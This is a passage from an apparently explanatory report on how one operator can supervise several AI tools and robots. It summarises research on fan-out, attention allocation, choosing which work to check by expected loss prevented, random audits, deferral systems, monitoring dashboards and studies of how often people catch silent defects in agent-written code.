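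When several requests are waiting, the operator also has to choose which to answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same time. One needs the time zone that defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs the rule on whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In the paper's model, an agent that lacks information can search old records, ask the operator, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it.

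No rule that scores each agent's request separately can always find the best order, because answering one question delays all the others. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, since it can keep working until the answer arrives. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimates how each pair of tasks would delay each other reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model behind these results assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the system knows how likely a search is to succeed, so real savings would probably be smaller.

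### Experiments with robots and drones

Olsen and Wood had eight people compete for cash prizes by searching for ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out, the average number of robots moving at once. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, a second type bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a route around whatever it could sense nearby. Average fan-out was 1.5 for the simple robots, 2.9 for the bouncing ones and 5.1 for the planners. In a competition with fewer obstacles, it was 9.1 for the planners. Fan-out therefore varied about sixfold with the robots and the difficulty of the maze, even though the controls were the same, so looking for a single human limit makes little sense.

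These figures include only robots in motion. If each tool in the running example stops while the operator visits it, a set of five would score four on this measure.

Another test by Olsen and Wood shows why an operator shouldn't aim for the highest possible fan-out. Slower robots take longer to reach an obstacle, so people can leave them alone for longer. When the bouncing robots were set to the lowest speed, an average of 4.4 were moving, compared with 1.6 when they were set to five times that speed. Multiplying the number of moving robots by their speed gives a rough measure of the ground covered, which was about 1.8 times as high at the fastest setting as at the slowest.

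Olsen and Wood also suggested measuring fan-out by adding robots until results stop improving, but they considered this too expensive to do. Crandall and Cummings ran such a test in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007). Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze in eight minutes. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map. This stood in for tasks such as identifying something on video. Any robot still in the maze when time ran out was lost.

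The number of objects fetched rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight fetched only about three more objects than teams of two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than the smaller teams. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at four to six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

The researchers then checked whether formulas could have predicted that result, but none did so consistently. The basic formula's answer depended on how many robots people had during the measurements. People with two kept changing the robots' routes, which made neglect time look short, while people with eight left them alone for longer. Including waiting time made the predictions more consistent but too low. People with more robots were also worse at choosing which one to help next. An operator who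 times a single AI tool to use the formula could easily underestimate neglect time in the same way.

The highest numbers come from jobs that leave the operator little to do. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) review an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which one person could control up to 12 Tomahawk missiles. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and the person managed only the overall mission. For drones attacking air defences, where the operator had more to decide, the estimate was five. Another group of researchers thought that one person who had to help with both navigation and cameras might manage two drones if the automation was reliable. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues doubt that such figures are comparable, since "control" meant something different in each study.

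The number of tools may also change during the day. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from one to seven. Sixteen of the viewers watched swarms of four to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between clips. Compared with when the swarm had been the same size all along, they tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease and the same or a lower workload after a small increase.

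The other 18 people saw bigger changes, in swarms of up to 24 drones. These carry-over effects on workload faded once the number of drones changed by eight or more, but people became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change resets the operator's mental state, but the evidence is thin because both the original effect and the sample were small. Watching short clips is also very different from making decisions about each tool. Still, adding tools one at a time takes little effort and seems sensible.

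*HELP* (2026) describes a system for training robots in which two people usually supervise 12 robots. That is six robots per person, but the two divide the work by task, not by robot. One stays at a virtual-reality station and takes control of robots that need rescuing. The other walks the floor, watches all the robots, resets their workspaces and decides which ones need a takeover. The developers divided the work this way to avoid the disruption of switching between tasks.

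Aviation researchers are studying teams of remote pilots who share a larger number of aircraft, and *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* applies queueing theory to them. Sharing can shorten waits. In the running example, if two operators had four tools each, a tool would wait an average of 2.4 minutes. If they shared all eight tools and whoever was free took the next request, the wait would fall to 1.4 minutes. This assumes that both operators know every tool equally well. If they don't, the extra time they spend working out what a tool was doing could cancel the gain.

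### When the operator has to read the work

Giving a robot a new destination takes an operator about as long whether the robot has been driving for two minutes or ten. An AI tool that runs for longer usually produces more output, which someone may have to read, so each check may take longer.

For the operator with four tools, fully checking every item would take 300 minutes a day for code, 240 for summaries, 100 for emails and 120 for invoices. The total is 760 minutes, or 158% of an eight-hour day, and the code and summaries alone would take more than a day. At this standard of checking, fan-out is below four whatever the tools' neglect times are, because letting the tools run unattended for longer would not reduce the checking time.

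Longer unattended runs might seem an obvious way to raise fan-out, but the effect depends on how review time grows. Suppose that each visit takes two minutes to regain the thread, plus one minute of review for every four minutes that the tool has worked. If *T* is the length of the run in minutes, then

fan-out = *T* / (2 + *T*/4) + 1

A 12-minute run gives 3.4 tools per person, as before. An hour gives 4.5 and four hours gives 4.9, but the figure stays below five however long the run, because longer runs spread the two minutes over more work without reducing the reading needed per minute of work.

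Long runs help the operator most when the result is short and easy to check, and they can even lower fan-out if long pieces of work are disproportionately hard to review. A four-hour code change may touch many files that depend on one another. If reviewing it took 100 minutes instead of 60, fan-out would be 240/102 + 1, or just under 3.4, slightly worse than with 12-minute runs. Another agent might search for four hours and return a single supplier's quote that the operator can confirm in three minutes. Fan-out would then be 240/5 + 1 = 49, so in practice the operator's attention would no longer be the limit.

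An agent that can finish a long task also does not necessarily have a long neglect time. If it completes four-hour jobs only half the time and the operator needs 95% of them to be right, it cannot safely work alone for four hours. And when a long run goes wrong near the start, the agent may waste most of the remaining time.

There is less direct evidence on AI agents than on robots, and much of it is self-reported. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 83% said agents reduced their workload and 72% said agents reduced their mental effort. Yet half of all respondents said that agents had lightened their work while also finding five or more parts of supervision very or extremely demanding. Developers most often gave these high ratings to understanding code they had not written themselves (59%), keeping track of changes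 across several files, sessions or agents (58%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

These answers are compatible, because an agent can save hours of typing and still leave the hardest part of the job to the developer. But they don't show how many agents are too many. Even if developers who ran more agents reported more fatigue, the agents might not be the cause, because a heavy workload could lead people both to start more agents and to feel more tired. People who cope well may also take on more agents, which would hide some of the strain. Expectations don't measure capacity well either. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), people who tried a display designed for parallel coding expected to supervise 1.44 more agents with it, but most had little experience running several at once.

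An operator can get a better answer by copying Crandall and Cummings and adding one tool at a time. The figure to watch is the sound work finished each week, minus the time spent repairing errors found later. If a fifth tool raises the number of finished items but the operator's checks of the other four become hasty, the damage may take weeks to appear in that figure. Planted errors would reveal it sooner, because the operator would start to catch fewer of them.

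## Deciding which work to check

Fully checking a day's output from the four tools would take 760 minutes, but suppose the operator has only 240. Those 240 minutes are the attention budget, the time an operator can spend on checking in a given period. People tend to spend much of it on whatever moves or flashes, which is a poor guide to where the serious errors are. A short calculation is a better guide, provided that the operator also checks some work at random.

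### How people divide their attention

John Senders, a pioneer of human factors research, studied how people watch several dials at once. He started from the Nyquist–Shannon theorem in signal theory. A signal's bandwidth is the highest frequency it contains, so a pointer with a high bandwidth tends to move quickly. To reconstruct the signal from separate readings, an observer has to take them at a rate of at least twice the bandwidth. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 cycles per second (hertz) needs one look a second, and one with a bandwidth of 0.05 hertz needs one look every ten seconds.

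Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter review these experiments and repeat one of them in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018). In Senders's 1964 study, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They looked at a dial with a bandwidth of *W* hertz about 0.05 + 2.44*W* times a second, not far from the theoretical 2*W*.

With six dials the fit to the theory was worse. Another five students looked at each dial about 0.18 + 0.61*W* times a second. By that formula the fastest dial, at 0.48 hertz, got about half the looks it needed, while the slowest, at 0.03 hertz, got more than three times what it needed. Senders thought that people might forget the state of the slow dials and look again to refresh their memory. Eisma and colleagues got very similar results when they showed six dials to 86 students and tracked their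 eyes. But the students looked at irregular intervals, and whether they looked at a dial depended on the angle and speed of its pointer at that moment.

For AI tools, the equivalent of bandwidth is how quickly the work can go wrong, which may have little to do with how quickly text appears. A coding agent can fill its log with hundreds of lines while doing exactly what it should. Suppose that a look at the agent takes *a* minutes, that it goes astray once every *m* minutes on average, and that each minute it then runs unnoticed costs as much as *w* minutes of the operator's time. If the operator looks every *T* minutes, an error waits *T*/2 minutes on average before the operator sees it. The total cost per minute is

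*a*/*T* + *wT*/(2*m*)

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*am*/*w*). With a one-minute look, one problem every ten hours and a *w* of 0.2, the best interval is about 77 minutes. If the agent went astray four times as often, the operator should look twice as often, not four times. The formula assumes that a look reveals the problem and that problems are rare compared with looks. It suits an agent that is still running. Finished work can wait in a queue, and a glance won't reveal a silent failure in it.

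Jaime Carbonell, another early researcher, modeled instruments that differ in importance, unlike Senders's dials, which all mattered equally. In Carbonell's model, looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, so the observer should choose the one with the highest risk. That risk is the probability that the pointer has crossed its limit, multiplied by the harm from missing it. The probability grows with the time since the last look.

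People may not follow such a rule. The SEEV model, by Christopher Wickens and colleagues, uses four factors to describe where people actually look: how much something stands out (salience), the work of moving the eyes or head to it (effort), how often the person expects something new there (expectancy), and how much the person thinks it matters (value).

Salience is probably the most misleading factor for someone with several chat windows open. A notification or new text attracts attention whether or not anything is wrong, while a silent failure attracts none. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested a version of the model against 25 studies of pilots who failed to notice unexpected events. Many aircraft accidents had happened partly because pilots missed events that did not stand out and were away from the centre of their vision.

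Effort misleads in a different way. The time a check takes should count, but small inconveniences can count for too much. An operator may put off opening a 40-page contract to check one clause when the next email is already on the screen. Expectancy helps only if the operator expects errors rather than activity. The email tool finishes 100 items a day and the invoice tool handles four foreign invoices, yet those four produce nearly a third as many errors as all the emails and cost almost as much. Operators should consider value, but their sense of it may come more from yesterday's complaint than from any estimate of costs.

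Tools in hidden windows are also harder to supervise. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, had 33 students do the dial task both with a full view and with everything blanked out except the dial they were looking at. Without peripheral vision, the students no longer divided their attention effectively among the dials. An operator who keeps each tool in its own browser tab has a similar handicap, because nothing in the other tabs can catch the eye.

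### Loss prevented per minute

Checking an item prevents a loss only if the item is wrong and the operator notices. The expected loss prevented by one check is therefore the failure rate times the catch rate times the cost of an uncaught failure. Checks take different amounts of time, so the useful figure is

loss prevented per minute = (failure rate × catch rate × cost) / minutes per check

For foreign-currency invoices this is (0.15 × 0.9 × 300)/3, or $13.50 a minute. The operator calculates the figure for each task class, then checks the classes from highest to lowest until time runs out.

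Without any checks, the expected loss from the four tools is $894 a day: $400 from code, $200 from emails, $180 from foreign invoices, $60 from summaries and $54 from standard invoices. The table shows how much of this loss the operator can expect to prevent in 240 minutes by following the rule, by giving each tool 60 minutes, or by following the rule with the invoice tool's average failure rate for both foreign and standard invoices.

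| Task class | Loss prevented per minute | Checks under the rule | Prevented by the rule | Prevented with equal time | Prevented using tool averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-currency invoices | $13.50 | 4 of 4 | $162 | $81 | $162 |
| Customer emails | $1.80 | 100 of 100 | $180 | $108 | $180 |
| Code changes | $0.93 | 8 of 20 | $112 | $56 | $14 |
| Standard invoices | $0.45 | 2 of 36 | $3 | $24 | $49 |
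| Summaries | $0.20 | 0 of 60 | $0 | $12 | $1 |
| Total | | | $457 | $281 | $405 |

The rule prevents 63% more loss than dividing the time equally does. Most of the difference comes from checking every foreign invoice and every email. The plan based on averages also covers those, but it spends 108 minutes on standard invoices to prevent a loss of $49. Checking seven code changes would take about as long and prevent a loss of $98.

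Checking everything would prevent only about $719 of loss a day, because the operator misses some errors even in work they check. The 240-minute plan prevents almost two-thirds of that in less than a third of the time. An hour spent checking code changes prevents $56 of loss, compared with $27 for standard invoices and $12 for summaries. If the operator could do other work worth $40 an hour, it would make sense to stop after the code changes, even with time left over.

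Sorting the work more finely can improve the plan. Suppose the half of the coding agent's changes with the lowest confidence figures contains 80% of the failures. Changes in that half then fail 16% of the time. Using all eight checks on that half would prevent $179 of loss instead of $112, in the same 120 minutes.

A less thorough check may also be worth more per minute. If a five-minute review of a code change caught 40% of errors, it would prevent $1.60 of loss a minute, compared with $0.93 for the 15-minute review that catches 70%. The operator could review all 20 changes in 100 minutes and prevent $160 of loss. But the 40% has to come from a test with planted errors, because people who skim can easily overestimate how many errors they catch.

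### What the calculation assumes

The failure rates are uncertain because they come from graded samples, but this often has little effect on which work to check first. The true failure rate for foreign invoices could be 5% or 30%, which would make a check worth $4.50 or $27 a minute, but foreign invoices come first either way. The order of emails and code is less certain. If emails failed 1% of the time instead of 2%, checking them would be worth $0.90 a minute, and they would fall just behind code. Getting that order wrong would cost only about $8 a day because checking either class would be worth nearly the same.

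The harm from a failure is harder to estimate than the failure rate. Only relative harm affects the order of checking, so an operator who can't put a dollar figure on a bad email can instead estimate how many bad emails would do as much harm as one wrong invoice. Classes that mix minor and serious failures are a bigger problem. If a fault on the payment page costs $2,000 and the usual fault costs far less, changes to that page belong in a separate class. For failures that could ruin the company, a firm limit on what the tool may do is safer than relying on an average.

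The calculation also treats errors as independent, though some may share a cause. Shared causes don't change the expected loss from a class if its failure rate stays the same, but they change the value of a check. If the email tool misreads a date format and sends ten customers the wrong delivery date, an operator who finds one of those replies can search for the other nine. The first few checks in a class can therefore be worth more than the formula estimates, and later ones less. Shared causes also make errors occur together, so bad days are worse than the average implies.

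This plan is based on a constant catch rate, which is doubtful by the hundredth email. If the operator caught only 45% of the errors in the second 50 emails, checking those emails would be worth $0.90 a minute, and switching to code would be slightly better. If tiredness reduced the catch rate for every class by the same proportion, the order would not change, but the plan would prevent less loss.

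Finally, the operator has to check the work before it can do damage. The email figures apply only if the tool holds each reply until the operator has read it. An operator who checks a reply an hour after it was sent may be able to apologize, but won't prevent the full $100 loss.

### Why some checks should be random

Under the plan in the table, the operator never checks a summary. If an update raised the summariser's failure rate from 5% to 50%, checking summaries would be worth $2 a minute, more than checking emails. But the operator would keep using the 5% figure, because nobody would be collecting new data.

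A few random checks reduce this problem at little cost. Suppose the operator gives up one code check each day and adds that time to the six minutes for standard invoices and two spare minutes. That leaves enough time to check two random summaries and five random standard invoices a day. The expected loss prevented falls from $457 to $448, but the operator sees about 40 summaries and 100 standard invoices in 20 working days.

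Small audits are slow to reveal a change. If the failure rate for standard invoices rose from 0.5% to 5%, the operator would have a 21% chance of finding an error on the first day, 68% within five days and 90% within ten. Meanwhile, the extra errors could cost up to $486 a day. After a known update, the operator should therefore regrade the tool at once instead of waiting for the audits to reveal a change. A single error is a reason to grade a larger sample, but it doesn't prove that the failure rate has changed, because even at the old rate the operator would find an error within ten days about 20% of the time.

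The random sample also has to be truly random. An operator who picks the eight most suspicious-looking code changes may catch more errors that day, but will overestimate how often the agent fails. Someone who always checks the first eight of the morning will learn nothing about the afternoon's work. The simplest solution is to choose most checks by expected value and a few at random, record which are which, and use only the random ones to estimate the failure rate for the whole class.

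In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) suggest a similar precaution for people, which is to give every fraud analyst some cases at random. Their system distributes suspected fraud cases according to which analyst is likely to judge each one correctly, so a strong analyst might get all the hard cases and then appear worse than their colleagues. The random cases would allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's performance had changed.

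### Scheduling help for robots

The loss-per-minute rule works for finished work. When the tools are still running, helping one now changes what the others will need later, so the best choice is much harder to calculate. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that overseeing AI agents is becoming a problem of allocating attention rather than giving commands. The paper tests no method for allocating attention, but robotics researchers have tested several.

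*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of which robots an operator should help as a restless bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing which slot machines to play. "Restless" means that a machine's state can change even when nobody is playing it, just as a robot can get stuck while the operator is helping another.

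The method requires each robot's position on its route, whether it is stuck, the probabilities that it will move on or get stuck with and without help, and the penalties for delay and assistance. It then calculates a number called the Whittle index for each state a robot can be in. If there were a fee for every moment of human help, the index would be the fee at which helping the robot and leaving it alone were equally good. Two operators would help the two robots with the highest indices, provided those are above zero. The index resembles the loss prevented per minute, but it also includes future consequences, so a robot approaching a difficult crossing may get help before it is stuck.

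Dahiya and colleagues tested the method without human participants, on up to 25 simulated delivery robots that each had seven waypoints to pass. Cases with up to four robots and two operators were small enough to solve exactly, and in these the method's penalty was at most 1.13 times that of the best possible plan. In larger cases, the method did better than three simpler ones. Helping only robots that were already stuck gave the worst results. The index was also very fast to use, because the program calculates it separately for each robot instead of considering every combination.

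Two assumptions make the method hard to transfer to AI tools. It takes the probabilities as known, whereas gamblers in bandit problems usually learn the odds as they play, so it gives no reason to make random checks. It also assumes that the system always detects which robots are stuck. An AI tool that failed while appearing to work normally might get a low index when it most needed help.

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) let robots learn from the help they receive, so helping a robot now can also reduce the need for help later. Their best method sends operators first to robots that are already stuck, then to those that are uncertain what to do, then to those at high risk of getting stuck. It measures uncertainty by training several copies of the robot's control network on different data and checking how much they disagree. It estimates risk with a model trained on earlier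 failures. At the start of training, stuck robots get no priority, because showing a robot what to do teaches it more than getting it unstuck. Operators must also stay with each robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.

The researchers ran 100 simulated robots with ten computer programs as supervisors. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. They measured the number of successes for a given amount of supervisor time, and the new method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives.

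In a further test, two people supervised four real robot arms over the internet as the arms pushed cubes around a table. The method still came first, but only by a small margin. The margin was small partly because a person could often choose among several equally good pushes. The robot learned from these varied examples and became uncertain which push to use, although any would have worked. Similarly, a coding agent that is uncertain which of two equally good variable names to use doesn't need help, so uncertainty alone is a weak reason to interrupt someone.

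The method also assumes that people understand each robot's situation immediately and lose no time when switching, so it favours plans that move people between robots often. An operator should include the time needed to regain context when estimating how long a check will take, and will usually do better to check several similar items together.

### Dividing cases between people and models

In a related field of research called learning to defer, a program learns which cases a model should decide and which should go to a person. Simple versions send every case where the model has low confidence to a person. That works badly if the person is no better than the model at those cases or has no time for them.

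DeCCaF, a system by Alves and colleagues, takes as input the cost of each kind of error and the number of cases each analyst can handle. One model estimates the probability that a bank account application is fraudulent. A second learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. A solver then assigns a batch of cases at once to minimize the expected cost of errors within those limits. Assigning cases one by one could use up the best analyst's time before the cases that needed it arrived.

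The tests used artificial applications based on real ones, and all nine analysts were simulated. In the main scenarios, missing a fraud cost about 17 times as much as rejecting an honest customer. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and clearly beat an earlier deferral method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random. There, its solver relied on estimates of which analyst decisions would be correct, and those estimates ranked the decisions worse than chance.

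The experiment also gave the model and each analyst about a tenth of the cases, so it was a good test of matching cases to analysts, but not of how much work to leave to the model. Lack of data is another obstacle for a small company. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, while the operator with four tools might have 60 graded items in a class. With so little data, a table of failure rates is probably safer than a trained model.

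DeCCaF treats an analyst's ability as fixed for the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that allows for ability changing with workload. FALCON bases its decisions on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled, within limits on the share of cases that may go to the person. In its fatigue model, accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%.

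FALCON learns its rule by trial and error on many simulated sequences of cases. Sending a case to the person earns a reward if their answer is right, but also moves them further along the fatigue curve. Training therefore favours rules that save a fresh person for the cases where human judgement helps most and send fewer cases to a tired one. A fixed confidence threshold would send the person the same hard case however tired they were.

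Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. They measured accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between person and model, and FALCON led the best alternative by 0.9 to 3 percentage points. On the everyday objects, with all methods trained for the particular pattern of fatigue, FALCON led by 0.8 points when human accuracy stayed high and by 5 points when it fell rapidly.

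The people in these tests were simulated too, so the size of the advantage depends on the fatigue curves the researchers used. One test used a real curve from a 1997 study, in which radiologists' success at finding abnormalities in mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still came first. But the system assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people do not recover during a session, so it does not account for breaks or runs of easier cases, which could change the best plan.

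*Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) estimates a new person's strengths from a small set of their answers, so the system does not need retraining when staff change. In the FALCON tests, it came last on the everyday objects, probably because a few answers give little information about a person's strengths across 100 categories. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025) addresses missing human answers and how to distribute work among experts. The question-ordering method in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* is still the closest recent method for AI agents.

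### Giving people the computed order

A schedule that works well in simulation may not help the person who has to follow it. In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, 2007), robots spent less time idle when the operator's tasks were ordered to get robots working independently again sooner, instead of first come, first served. Experiments with real operators have been less encouraging.

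In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had people search a simulated building for victims with six robots, which sometimes broke down. In one condition, a panel listed every robot that needed help. In another, it showed one robot at a time, in the order they had failed. All the repairs were equally difficult, so the order of repair should have made no difference. The 30 people in the analysis found similar numbers of victims either way, but they were slower to select a robot with a victim in view when they saw one alarm at a time. These delays added up to 1,548 seconds on average, compared with 1,303 with the full list.

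A second experiment used eight robots and four kinds of failure, which took different amounts of time to repair. The computer could now show the quickest repair first, which in theory gets the most robots working again. Thirty people tried this order, a first-come, first-served order, and the full list. Showing the quickest repair first did not significantly increase the number of victims found or the ground covered. People who used the full list overlooked more of the victims that appeared on camera.

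Lewis and colleagues suggest that people may switch tasks more easily when they choose the moment themselves. Someone with a full list can also deal with two related problems together. These are reasons for the operator with four tools to use the loss-per-minute figures as a ranked list at the start of the day. Foreign invoices go at the top, but the operator chooses when to check them.

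## Displays and checks that expose errors

After deciding which work to check, the operator needs a display that shows which tool needs attention and a way to check a single result for silent failure. Recent experiments suggest that a better display helps people keep several tools running but does not make them much better at finding errors.

### What to show for each tool

An operator coming back from a meeting needs to know what each tool is doing, whether it is waiting for an answer, what has changed since the last look, and what evidence there is that the work is correct. For the four tools, the display might look like this:

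| Tool | State | Needs from the operator | Changed since last look | Evidence of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice tool | No signal for three hours | Find out whether it is still running | Unknown | Unknown |
| Email tool | Running, six replies on hold | Approve a refund above the limit | 14 new drafts | Order record beside each draft |
| Summariser | Finished | Review one summary | One supplier contract | Links to the contract's clauses |
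| Coding agent | Running for 50 minutes | Nothing | Three files | No test run yet |

The invoice tool comes first because a tool that has crashed can't report the problem. If the display kept showing its last status, "running", the operator would have no reason to check it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents report their state, includes a sample display that puts unresponsive agents at the top, marks their last known tasks as out of date, and shows how long ago each agent last sent a signal. The layout is sensible, but the sample uses made-up data, so it doesn't show whether people work better with it.

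The last column is the hardest to fill because a tool's report that it has finished is no evidence that the work is right.

### How developers keep track of several agents

For *ParallelPilot*, researchers interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft Research in June 2026, all of whom regularly ran several coding agents at once. Most worked with two to four sessions, and eight said three was typical. They usually started a second session because they were waiting for the first to finish. The researchers grouped what the developers did into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging.

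To plan, developers divided a large goal into tasks that could run at the same time and gave each agent the relevant files, constraints and criteria for success. They often picked one main task to follow closely and left the others for later. To isolate the agents, 11 of the 14 developers split the work so that no two agents would change the same code. One developer had found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

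One developer couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in the first window by the time they got back to it. Seven developers made up for poor memory by keeping text files of decisions and results, which they could also give to the next session. Ten arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance.

The developers triaged their sessions by looking for four signals that one needed attention now: an agent had finished, had a question, had hit an error, or was taking much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but developers missed these signals most often. Some came back to a session and found that it had been waiting for them all along.

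The researchers then built a tool to support these practices. Its planning page warns when two tasks would change the same file or when one depends on the other's result. For each session, its logger keeps the full record, a medium-length account of decisions and progress, and a one-line summary. The dashboard sorts tasks into done, running and next, and a task's card blinks when the agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green, but the task moves to "done" only after the developer confirms the result.

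Sixteen developers tried the new tool in August 2026. Each had 20 minutes for six small programming tasks with it, and another 20 minutes for six similar tasks with only the ordinary coding assistant. Half used the new tool first.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
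| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the output (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and the developers ran about one more agent at peak. The small differences in the last three rows were not statistically significant. With only 16 people, a modest improvement in control could have gone undetected, but the gain in noticing was large. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose the new tool and three chose the ordinary one.

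Some participants thought the tool had made them less familiar with the work. Without it, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing whenever they switched windows, which was tedious but helped them remember. One reported "not thinking as hard" with the tool. Another tended to press ahead and ask the agents fewer follow-up questions.

The 63% is a gain in speed, and the study did not measure how well people found mistakes. The researchers compared the finished code with the screen recordings to confirm that the changes existed, but nobody had to review code in the experiment. If an operator's tools produced 63% more work and the total checking time stayed the same, each item would get 39% less of it. More errors could then slip through even if the operator knew exactly what every tool was doing.

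It is also unclear which part of the tool helped, because the researchers tested all the parts together. Developers whose ratings for planning improved most tended to have the biggest gains in throughput, while those with better ratings for monitoring tended to feel more efficient. Avoiding conflicts between agents may therefore have mattered more than the dashboard.

### When wrong work looks finished

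*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find silent failures. The study began with interviews of 12 regular AI users, some of whom had realised only afterwards that they had accepted work without examining it. Then 36 people who knew some Python did six short programming tasks with a coding agent.

Each person had six tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, the code contained a silent defect but passed the automatic checks that came with the task. In the remaining two, the code failed those checks and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

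People readily noticed the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from one person in 12 to nine in 12 depending on the task, but confidence hardly varied. Average confidence that the code met every requirement was 4.08 out of 5 in the task with the lowest rate and 4.50 in the task with the highest. Of the people who missed a defect and rated their confidence, 79% chose 4 or 5.

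Experience with Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Almost everyone did some checking of their own. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Code contained a silent defect | 71 |
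| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect by other means, bringing the total to 28. The biggest loss came from checks that had little to do with what might be wrong, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its code. In five cases, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

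After seeing their results from the first half, people fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of those checks exposed the defect. Practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant also said the results had made them suspect a trap. An operator whose tools are usually right has less reason for suspicion, so catch rates in everyday work could well be lower.

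A visible failure may briefly make people more alert. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the evidence is weak, but an operator who has just caught an error should probably not rely on staying alert.

Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measurements, so that the researchers could look for outward signs that someone was checking well. No watch measurement reliably distinguished people who fixed a defect from those who missed it, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. People who fixed defects moved their eyes less on average, but among those who fixed one defect and missed another, the differences disappeared or reversed. This is a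 reason to be cautious about using gaze to decide when a tool should have less autonomy.

Time and typing were more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But fixing a defect takes time too, so the longer sessions are partly a result of finding it, and an operator can't raise their catch rate just by keeping a task open longer.

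### Diagnostic evidence

A check is useful only if an error would change its result. In one task set by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example didn't necessarily expose the error, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't either. A test with a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would expose it, because the total should be zero and the faulty code would return $50.

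The same reasoning applies to a foreign-currency invoice. Suppose a supplier in Toronto bills the operator's company "$2,400", meaning Canadian dollars. The company keeps its accounts in US dollars, and a Canadian dollar is worth 0.72 US dollars on the invoice date, so the correct entry is 2,400 × 0.72 = $1,728. If the invoice tool reads the amount as US dollars, it enters $2,400.

| Check | Correct entry: $1,728 | Wrong entry: $2,400 |
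|---|---|---|
| Do the items on the invoice add up to its total? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the entry in this supplier's usual range of $1,500 to $2,500? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the number in the accounts the same as on the invoice? | No | Yes |
| Does the entry equal the Canadian total times the exchange rate? | Yes | No |

Only the conversion tests whether the tool got the currency right. Checking the sum of the items or the usual range does not expose this error. Comparing the two numbers is worse, because a hurried operator would approve the wrong entry and question the correct one.

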